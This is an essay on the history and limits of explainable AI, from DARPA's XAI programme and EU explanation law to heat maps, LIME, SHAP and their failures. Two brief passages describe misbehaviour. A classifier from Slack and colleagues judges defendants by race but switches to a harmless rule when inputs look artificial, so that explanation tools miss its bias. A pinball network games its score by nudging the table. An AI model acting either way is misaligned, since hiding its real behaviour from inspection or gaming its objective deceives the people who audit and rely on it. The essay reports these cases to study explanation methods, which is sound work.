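DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described the problem as partly "the result of AI's success". It gave roughly the usual history, in which early programs could explain themselves but performed poorly in the real world, and the methods that replaced them performed better but were harder to explain. DARPA credited earlier researchers with "significant work" on explanation, citing five examples dated from 1975 to 2004, and did not suggest that anyone had neglected the subject.

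DARPA wanted explanations for end users, the people who depend on a system's output. One of its two examples was an intelligence analyst whose software picks out items of interest from large collections of video, images and other data. The software raises many false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which items to pursue. The other example was an operator who tests an autonomous vehicle, such as a drone, and must decide when to rely on it in later missions. Zeiler and Fergus had looked inside AlexNet to build a better network, but neither of these users can redesign the model. The analyst needs to know whether to believe a particular alert.

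The day after the call appeared, the programme's manager, David Gunning (2016), presented it to bidders in slides with the same title. He listed six questions that users could not get answered: why the system had acted as it did, why it had not done something else, when it would succeed, when it would fail, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. Three of the six concern the system's general behaviour, so explaining one output at a time could not answer them.

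### The chart and the three strategies

Gunning's slides included the chart that Rudin later criticised for having no data behind it. The chart plots accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. It shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method, decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable, and the other methods in between. DARPA did not claim to have measured any of this. The slides label the explainability axis "notional", and Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, again call the graph notional. In 2016 DARPA wrote that there "is" an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, but three years later Gunning and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be" one.

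Even so, the chart set the programme's aim of making models more explainable while keeping them accurate. DARPA suggested three ways to do this and welcomed other approaches.

- *Deep explanation* changes a deep network, or the way it is trained, so that it learns features people can name. Alternatively, a second network learns to put the first one's decisions into words.
- *Interpretable models* are readable from the start. One of DARPA's examples was a method for learning short rule lists that Rudin had helped to develop.
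- *Model induction* treats any model as a black box, tries it on many inputs, and infers a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. DARPA's example was LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had published earlier that year.

Model induction was the pedagogical approach of the 1990s under a new name. It had the same weakness, since a simpler model that gives the same answers may reach them differently. DARPA also suggested that researchers might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. The technical part of the call did not require a plausible explanation to match what the model had computed.

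### Eleven teams

Gunning told bidders to expect 8 to 12 development teams, each costing about $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose eleven, and work began in May 2017. If each was paid within that range, the eleven together cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation.

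Each development team had to supply both an explainable model and an interface that let users question it. The teams' methods varied widely, as five examples from Gunning and Aha show.

| Team | Source of its explanations |
|---|---|
| Charles River Analytics | Adds or removes concepts that a person has defined, and models how each change affects the network |
| Raytheon BBN | Matches single units to concepts such as "wheel", so that the system can call something a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars |
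| Oregon State University | Trains a small network to reduce a decision to a few features, which experts then name |
| Texas A&M University | Trains simpler models to imitate deep ones |
| Rutgers University | Picks the training examples that best convey why the model decided as it did |

The Texas A&M approach is recognisably the one Craven and Shavlik used twenty years earlier. Raytheon BBN's approach depends on finding units that each stand for one concept, a search Frosst and Hinton had thought it wise to give up.

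### Tests with users

DARPA took the testing of explanations more seriously than most researchers had. Gunning and Aha argue that researchers can't measure how good an explanation is from the model alone and need experiments with people. The US Naval Research Laboratory served as independent evaluator. In the first 18 months, each team would test its system on a problem it chose. In the remaining 30 months, the laboratory planned to set common problems, which would have given research on explanation something like the contest it had lacked.

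The experiments compared four conditions. Users worked with the new system without explanations, with partial explanations, or with full explanations, while a control condition used a standard system that could not produce explanations. The important comparison is between the new system with full explanations and the same system without them, because it separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of using a different model.

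The evaluator's measures included users' ratings of the explanations, their ability to predict what the system would do, their performance on the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. They did not include the explanations' faithfulness to how the system worked. The prediction test would catch an explanation that was wrong about the system's behaviour, but not one that was wrong only about its mechanism.

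Some of the results were encouraging. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), by the Charles River team, reports a study in which people did a task alone, then with an AI system, and then with the same system after receiving its explanations. With explanations, people understood the system better and did better at the joint task, and the team found no evidence of significant improvement without them. The team was testing its own method, on a task it had chosen to be hard enough for the AI to be of some help. The researchers were struck by how wrong people's first ideas about the system were. The Oregon State team found that people also needed a procedure for using explanations. Those who followed a structured review of the AI's actions, adapted from one the army uses after exercises, found more of the flaws in its reasoning and raised fewer false alarms.

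Gunning, Eric Vorm, Jennifer Wang and Matt Turek reviewed the whole programme in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021). They report that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was difficult enough, and the effort of reading them could make people do worse. They were most useful when the AI was wrong. The finding about preference is the weakest of these, since people may well like an explanation that misleads them. The finding about effort agrees with the apartment-price experiments, in which people who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing its mistakes.

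Research outside the programme was less encouraging. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), many experiments had found no conclusive evidence that explanations improve performance on realistic tasks, such as making judgements with an AI's advice or analysing images. Several suggested that telling people how certain the model was about a prediction did more to help them rely on it appropriately than explanations did. DARPA had assumed in 2016 that explanations would be "essential" for users to trust AI appropriately, but by 2021 the evidence supported only the claim that they sometimes help.

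### A right to explanation

The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, put pressure on companies whether or not they were interested in research. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions made with the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

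Recital 71, part of the preamble, says that the safeguards should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but Article 22 does not mention explanation. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves. Articles 13, 14 and 15 require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, and Article 15 applies when a person asks what it holds.

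Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, both at Oxford, argued in June 2016 that the regulation would in effect create a "right to explanation", which would let people ask about decisions an algorithm made about them. They expected this to be difficult for industry but also saw an opportunity for computer scientists to design algorithms that people could understand. The phrase spread quickly, and papers on XAI often cited the new right as a reason for the research.

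Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied in a paper whose title states that no such right exists in the GDPR. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a particular decision after the system has made it. Only the second would be the right that Goodman and Flaxman described, and they gave several reasons for thinking that the law did not contain it:

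- The only text that mentions it is a recital. The European Parliament had proposed putting a similar right into the binding articles, and the final version left it out, apparently on purpose.
- Articles 13 and 14 apply before there is any decision to explain, so the "logic involved" can only mean the system's general workings. Article 15 uses the same words, so it presumably means the same thing.
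- Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by machine, so an organisation might escape it by giving a person a small part in the process.

They concluded that people had a limited right to be informed. Their second argument was the most important, but it could also be used against them. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in 2017 that information is "meaningful" only if it is useful to the person receiving it, and that someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know something about that refusal. On their reading, the same words could require different information before and after a decision.

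### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided the question in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the customer's credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, then asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to do.

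The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that a person is entitled to an explanation of "how the decision was taken in respect of him or her". The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. Under the judgment, a detailed description of every step is inadequate for the same reason. The court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

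The lender's formula from the beginning of this history provides an example. If the lender requires a score of 50, the applicant who scored 47 with one late payment could be told that they would have scored 55 without it. They would then know what counted against them and, if the late payment is an error, what to dispute. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed explanations of this kind in 2017, partly because companies could provide them without revealing the model's internal workings.

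On the main point, the ruling favours Goodman and Flaxman's conclusion over Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's. It relies on Article 15, which is binding, so the weakness of the recital did not matter. The court had already weakened the third objection in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

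The ruling is harder to apply to a neural network. It requires an explanation to be both faithful ("actually applied") and simple ("can understand"). A short formula can meet both requirements. For a large network, a company may be able to supply either the exact calculation, which nobody can read, or a readable approximation, which may not match what the network did. Stating what change would have reversed the result avoids part of the difficulty, because the statement can be checked against the network's outputs. But it describes only those outputs, so it does not reveal the procedure, and the court did not say that it would be enough by itself.

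### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet

The EU has since written a right to explanation into the body of a law. Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be one of the high-risk kinds listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, though Article 86 excludes those listed under critical infrastructure. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so a manager who rejects a candidate on a program's advice may also have to give an explanation.

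Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU adopted amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that they postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the general starting date did not change. So on the text alone, Article 86 has applied since August.

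It is less certain that anyone can rely on Article 86, because the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody has a claim. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the EU would have postponed the article if it had wanted to. Until a court or regulator settles this, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim about a fully automated decision.

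### COMPAS: secrecy is not complexity

In Dun & Bradstreet's case, the Court of Justice also ruled that a company claiming that information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

American courts faced the same question over COMPAS, the commercial risk score whose accuracy Rudin matched with three rules. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after seeing his COMPAS score. He argued that he could not challenge the score because its maker, Northpointe, would not disclose how it was calculated. In July 2016 the state's supreme court rejected his appeal and ruled that judges could keep using the score if they received written warnings about its limits and did not treat it as decisive.

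The score was opaque to Loomis, probably because its weights were unpublished rather than because it was complicated. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five things: the person's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and employment record, and history of failing to comply with conditions. The guide does not give the weights. The model is the same kind as the lender's formula, and publishing the weights would make it about as readable as any model in this history.

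Secrecy about COMPAS left even simple facts in dispute. Critics, including Rudin, have usually said that it uses more than 130 factors. That is roughly the number of questions on the form, and the company says its risk scores use only six of them. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed in 2018 that a weighted score with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Their result shows that courts did not need anything more elaborate, but it can't show how COMPAS calculates its scores.

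Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with an almost perfect record of rehabilitation, was refused parole in 2016 after receiving a high COMPAS score. He found that an official had answered one of the questions about him wrongly. With a formula like the lender's, he could have worked out in a few seconds how much the mistake had mattered, but he could not show this without COMPAS's weights.

Journalists at ProPublica studied the score without seeing its formula. In May 2016 they compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what those people did in the next two years. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely to have been classed as higher risk as white defendants who were not. Northpointe replied that people with the same score were arrested again at similar rates whatever their race. Both findings can be true when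 the groups' overall re-arrest rates differ. Explaining the formula would not have settled the argument, which is about what fairness requires.

COMPAS became a standard example in papers on explaining neural networks, though it illustrates the problem of secrecy rather than complexity. A law or court order can quickly end secrecy, but disclosure would not help explain Kimi K3, whose parameters are already public. Most commercial language models are both secret and complex, so disclosing them would still leave the harder problem of explaining how they work.

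### Counting the revival

DARPA's funding and the European law came just as research on explainable AI began to grow quickly, but it is hard to say how much of the growth they caused or how little work had been done before. For a widely read survey published in 2019, Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched the Scopus database for papers using terms connected with explainable AI. They found work on interpretable models throughout the years they covered, but interest in techniques for explaining models became widespread only from 2017. This fits the view that DARPA's programme gave the field its name and much of its momentum, though LIME and Lipton's paper had both appeared before the programme began.

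Raw publication counts exaggerate a topic's growth when the whole field of AI is growing. Stanford University's AI Index counted about 88,000 AI publications in 2010 and more than 240,000 in 2022, so the number of papers on a topic had to nearly triple for its share to stay the same. Papers that use the words "explainable AI" started from almost nothing, so their share rose, but the share of research on explanation as a whole may not have.

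A count by keyword also misses work that used other words. The main pre-2016 works on explanation described here use the terms "explanation" (MYCIN), "extracting" rules and "comprehensible" models (Craven and Shavlik), "intelligible" models (Caruana) and "visualizing" networks (Zeiler and Fergus). A title search for "explainable AI" would miss all of them and show nothing for thirty years. It would find a 2004 paper by Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso, one of the five early works that DARPA cited. Their system, which did not involve neural networks, let players of a military training game ask computer-controlled soldiers why they had acted as they did.

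Part of the apparent lull before 2016 therefore comes from the change of name. This weakens the claim of neglect but does not refute it, because the older work could have continued while becoming a smaller share of a much larger field. Settling the question would require counting each year's papers on explaining AI, whatever name they used, as a share of all AI papers.

### Older work and the psychology of explanation

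People who adopt a new name for a field can also overlook earlier work in it. Alun Preece, a computer scientist at Cardiff University who had worked on expert systems, argued in *Asking "Why" in AI* (2018) that the basic problems of explainable AI were far from new and that research from the expert-system period offered ways to make progress on them. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) likewise remarks that people seemed to be rediscovering a problem researchers had studied since the beginning of AI.

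Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg of the University of Melbourne made a related complaint in *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (2017), that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves rather than for users. They looked through the papers on a reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI and found that few drew on research by psychologists, philosophers and others into how people explain things. They called this a light scan, and one workshop's list is a small sample, so it supports their general complaint better than it supports any exact figure.

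In a long review of that research, Miller set out what the field had missed. People usually ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, even when they do not mention the alternative. They expect one or two causes chosen from many, and the choice depends on what the listener already knows, as Clancey had also pointed out. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Explaining is also part of a conversation, so a good answer depends on the question and on what has already been said. Many XAI methods produce a list of every input with a numerical score, which meets few of these expectations.

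The charge does not fit DARPA very well. Its call cited Shortliffe and Swartout, as well as the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's work on explanation, and one of its six questions was "why not something else?" By 2019 Gunning and Aha were citing Miller and repeating Clancey's lesson that a summary of a system's inner workings may not be a sufficient explanation. The psychology team included Mueller and Hoffman, whose review with Clancey traced explanation systems back to the 1970s. Mueller and colleagues also argued that the real test of an explanation is how well people perform with the system. But only one of the twelve teams worked on psychology, and its first summary of theories of explanation was due six months after the others had started building.

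Outside DARPA the response was slower. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) cites an estimate that only about 20 per cent of projects evaluating XAI methods involved human subjects. Computer-based measures are much cheaper, but they are hard to compare with one another and may not reflect what people prefer. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) cites several studies which found that most XAI work relied on the researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation.

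## Tests of heat maps and feature scores

Many of the new field's best-known methods score each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers call these scores feature attributions. For a table of data, the scores form a list of numbers, which fits Miller's account of human explanation badly. For a photograph, they form a heat map, or saliency map, in which the highest-scoring pixels are brightest. In 2018, researchers at Google found that some popular heat maps looked much the same whether or not the network had learned anything.

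### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If *f* is a network's score for "dog", the simplest heat map gives pixel *i* the score

*Eᵢ* = ∂*f* / ∂*xᵢ*

A program can compute these scores for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network, much as training does for the weights. For the lender's formula, the gradient is the list of weights (2, −8 and −30) for every applicant. For a neural network, the gradient varies with the input and describes only the effect of tiny changes. If a network already gives a picture a probability near 100% of showing a dog, changing one pixel slightly may have no effect, so the gradient can be close to zero even at the pixels that produced that high probability.

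Researchers developed many variants:

- *Gradient × input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- *Integrated gradients* gradually turns a baseline, such as a black image, into the real image. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change.
- *Guided backpropagation* discards negative values at each layer on the way back, which gives sharper pictures. It is the replacement for Zeiler and Fergus's method that *Striving for Simplicity* introduced.
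- *Grad-CAM* uses gradients to find which filters in the last convolutional layer matter most for the answer, and highlights the regions where those filters responded.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, never looks inside the model. To explain why a program classed an email as spam, LIME makes many copies of the email with random words missing and runs the program on all of them. It then fits a simple model *g*, usually a short weighted score, by minimising

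Σ *π*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + *Ω*(*g*)

Here *f*(*z*) is the program's output for an altered copy *z*, and *π*(*z*) gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The last term, *Ω*(*g*), penalises *g* for using many words. The weights in *g* are the explanation. TREPAN worked similarly in the 1990s, but it tried to describe a whole network, whereas LIME describes a model's behaviour only around one input.

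Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP in 2017. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. In SHAP the inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Imagine that all *n* inputs start at baseline values and switch to their real values one at a time. An input's score is the average change in the output when its turn comes, taken over every possible order:

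*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs. |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only those inputs have their real values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before input *i*. Twenty inputs give more than a million combinations to run, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

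### Different models with the same scores

Suppose two models each take two on/off inputs, *x* and *y*, and the baseline is both off. The first model outputs 1 only when both inputs are on, and the second outputs 1 when at least one is on. When both inputs are on, both models output 1.

In the "both on" model, switching on the first input changes nothing and switching on the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each input comes second in one of the two possible orders, so SHAP gives each a score of 0.5. In the "at least one on" model, the first input raises the output and the second changes nothing, so each again scores 0.5. But switching *x* off would change the output of the "both on" model to 0 and leave the output of the "at least one on" model at 1. A person who saw only the scores could not tell which would happen.

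The "exactly one on" network from the beginning of this history outputs 0 when both inputs are on. The first input to be switched on raises the output to 1 and the second lowers it back to 0, so both have a SHAP score of 0. A reader might conclude that neither input matters, although switching off either one would change the output to 1.

The other methods need formulas that also work for inputs between 0 and 1. The simplest are *xy* for "both on", *x* + *y* − *xy* for "at least one on" and *x* + *y* − 2*xy* for "exactly one on". The table gives each input's score when both inputs are on.

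| Method | Both on | At least one on | Exactly one on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| LIME, counting all four combinations equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| LIME, halving the weight for each input switched off | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The gradient distinguishes the models, but it gives both inputs a score of 0 in the "at least one on" model, even though that model's output would be 0 if both were off. LIME's scores depend on how quickly it discounts altered copies as they become less like the original, a setting that many users never examine.

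### The horse and the photographer's tag

These methods have also found real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs with snow behind every wolf but none of the huskies. They showed some of its answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after LIME highlighted the snow.

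The researchers had planted the fault in that experiment, but nobody knew about the one in the best-known later case. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network. The other was an older type of program that, like AlexNet's closest rival, summarises measurements from across the image as statistics called Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses very accurately.

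The researchers made heat maps with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels, whose scores add up to the output. The map highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector program. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in that corner naming their source, and hardly any other photographs had one. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers had collected the images automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and neither they nor the contestants noticed the tags for many years.

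Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested whether the Fisher vector program relied on the tag, as the heat map suggested. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the program became much less confident, while the neural network's answers hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the program changed its answer from "car" to "horse". This experiment is much stronger evidence than the heat map, but the map gave them the idea for it. The test score could not have revealed the fault, because the test photographs had the same tags.

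The paper's title refers to a horse that, around 1900, seemed able to count but was reacting to its questioners' movements. Another of the paper's examples is a network that played a computer version of pinball better than people. The heat maps showed that it ignored the flippers. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball kept crossing a high-scoring switch. On a real machine, this nudging would soon have ended the game.

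Lapuschkin and colleagues admit that inspecting heat maps by eye is laborious and does not scale well, so they wrote a program that sorts a classifier's heat maps into groups of similar ones. For horses, it found four strategies, two of which relied on the tag. It also found a fault in the neural network that people had missed when they looked through heat maps for all 20 categories. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain blue strips that the researchers had added to make the photographs square. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which describes a set of tools for such analyses, still uses the horse photographs as a demonstration.

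### Randomising the network

Finding a tag shows that a heat map can be right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested heat maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. The weights contain everything the network has learned, so a heat map that stays the same after the replacement can't be showing what the network learned.

They ran two tests. In the first, they randomised a trained image network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and made new heat maps at each stage. In the second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. This network memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

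| Heat map | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected patches |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs scrambled, but the object's shape still visible | The same |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but still a plausible picture |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also produced the same maps when the weights were random. The results for gradient × input and integrated gradients depended on whether the maps kept the sign of each score. Once the researchers had randomised the top layers, the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative had no relation to the original ranking. But when the map showed only the size of each score, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had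 randomised several blocks of layers.

The arithmetic of gradient × input explains part of this. A black pixel has the value 0, so its score is 0 whatever its gradient. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, only the digit can show up in the heat map, even if the network is random. Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, where a pixel's gradient depends only on which units near it are active. In a plain area, the same units are active around every pixel, so all the pixels get the same score. Pixels near an edge get different scores, so edges stand out even if the filter has learned nothing.

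An edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no training and no model, produced pictures very similar to some of the heat maps. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted next to the answer "bird" may easily assume the network gave that answer because of the outline. Adebayo and colleagues warned that this is confirmation bias.

### Objections to the test

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to an earlier version of the work in 2018. They argued that the similarity came from ignoring the signs of the scores and from including pixels that must score zero because they match the baseline. When they corrected both, the maps of the random and trained networks were uncorrelated. This answers the criticism that the scores don't depend on the network, but it doesn't help a doctor whose heat map shows only the size of the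 scores.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises the more general objection that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. If a photograph contains one large object, a trained network and a random one may both respond most to that object, so similar maps prove little. The study therefore used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its map for the trained network differed visibly from its map for the random one. The plain gradient also passed, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

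The objection weakens the claim that guided backpropagation is useless. But the method's maps seem to depend on the network for some images and not for others, and a user with only one map cannot tell whether that map depends on the network.

Researchers also sometimes read too much into a passed test, which shows only that the heat maps depend on the network's weights. A program that used the weights as the starting point for generating random dots would pass, because new weights would produce new dots. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied the test to the heat maps of a new kind of image network. The maps changed when the weights did, and the paper took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

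### Disagreement between methods

LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs, many of which don't resemble the real data. TREPAN's invented cases sometimes had the same problem. In 2020, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues, including Sameer Singh, one of LIME's inventors, exploited this weakness. They built a classifier that judged real defendants by race but switched to a harmless rule whenever an input looked artificial. LIME and SHAP mostly reported the harmless rule.

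Methods can give different answers about the same prediction even if nobody is cheating. The lender's simple formula shows why. The applicant has ten-year-old accounts, one late payment and half the credit limit in use. For SHAP's baseline, suppose a typical applicant has eight-year-old accounts, no late payments and 30 per cent of the limit in use.

| Method | Age of accounts | Late payments | Share of limit in use |
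|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −8 | −30 |
| Gradient × input | 20 | −8 | −15 |
| SHAP | 4 | −8 | −6 |

Each method gives the largest score to a different input, and none is wrong. The gradient measures the effect of adding one unit to each input, and one unit of the last input is the entire credit limit. Gradient × input shows how many points each input contributes to the formula. SHAP compares the applicant with a typical one, so choosing a different typical applicant would change the scores. An applicant who wants to know what counted most against them can't choose between these answers without knowing what each one measures.

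Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues studied how often explanation methods disagree in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had met such disagreements in their work. They then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, on tables, text and images, and found that the methods often disagreed. Their measures included how many of the top features two explanations shared, and whether the scores had the same order and sign.

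The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Some chose the newer method or the one with better theory behind it, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is particularly worrying because people use these methods to find out when a model is doing something unexpected, and a data scientist who prefers the explanation that mentions the horse would miss the tag.

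### What the scores cannot show

Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that some methods can do no better than random guessing at certain common tasks. One such task is telling whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The method is *complete*, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output.
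- The method is *linear*, meaning that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- The family of possible models is moderately rich, so that a model can behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose a model has one input, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. A complete method must then give the input a score of 1. But the output might have risen steadily all the way, reached 1 early and stayed there, or climbed to 2 and fallen back to 1. The score is 1 in all three cases, so it doesn't show whether a little more of the input would raise the output, as in the first case, leave it unchanged, as in the second, or lower it, as in the third.

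The result does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and gives the correct direction in this example. Like the hardness proofs about networks, the result concerns the worst case, so SHAP may still be informative about many of the models people train. But a user who has only the scores cannot tell whether their model is one of them.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. If an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would have got them the loan, the bank can change the income and run the model again. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this kind of explanation in 2017, and the EU's Court of Justice later suggested it.

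It works much less well for images. Browne and Swift point out that a program finds such an explanation by looking for the smallest change that gives a different answer:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*), subject to *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

where *d* measures how far the altered input *x′* is from the original *x*. Since 2014 researchers had been solving the same problem to produce *adversarial examples*, images with changes too slight for a person to notice that make a network confidently give a wrong answer. "Your income would have had to be £45,000" explains a refusal, but "these pixels would have had to be slightly greener" explains nothing.

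Wachter and her colleagues had replied that adversarial examples change many pixels slightly, whereas a good explanation changes only a few inputs. Browne and Swift answer that changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a network, and that such a change is no easier to understand. They conclude that the difference between an explanation and an adversarial example lies in what the inputs mean, so explaining an image network would require finding meaningful quantities in its hidden layers.

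### Why the errors went unnoticed

Researchers judged heat maps largely by eye because they had no correct ones to compare them with, a limitation that *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* acknowledges in its own experiments. Adebayo and colleagues observe that visual appeal had often guided the design of new methods. Selecting for appeal favours maps that trace the object's outline, as an edge detector does. Guided backpropagation looked better than the plain gradient partly because its maps were sharper, but of the two, only guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

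Researchers can work around the lack of correct answers by building a fault into a model and checking whether an explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Michael Muelly, Hal Abelson and Kim did this in 2022 with networks trained to rely on planted signals in images. They assumed, realistically, that the user would not know what to look for. Feature attributions and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective at revealing the signals, especially those that did not look like objects, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes highlighted a planted signal that the network did not use. The horse tag may have been an unusually easy case because it was a separate object in a corner where no horse would be.

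*The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), an overview from the research laboratory of France's data protection authority, concludes that no method had achieved consensus after more than ten years of research and that some popular techniques lack robustness. It suggests that the field has trouble agreeing on scientific foundations because AI developers and the public want different things from it.

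### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Been Kim of Google DeepMind worked on the 2018 randomisation tests, the planted signals and the impossibility theorems. She has since moved from describing what a network does to teaching people at least part of what it has learned. Grace Huckins describes this work in *The Prediction Revolution*, a book due in December 2026. *MIT Technology Review* published an excerpt in November, and Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises it.

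Lisa Schut, Kim and colleagues tried the idea with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself and become stronger than any human. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns associated with its choice of moves, and called these patterns concepts. They kept a concept only if it seemed new to human chess and a weaker version of the network played better after training on examples of it.

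Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words, but all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions. Kim took the approach from educational research, in particular the idea of a "zone of proximal development", the range of things a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help.

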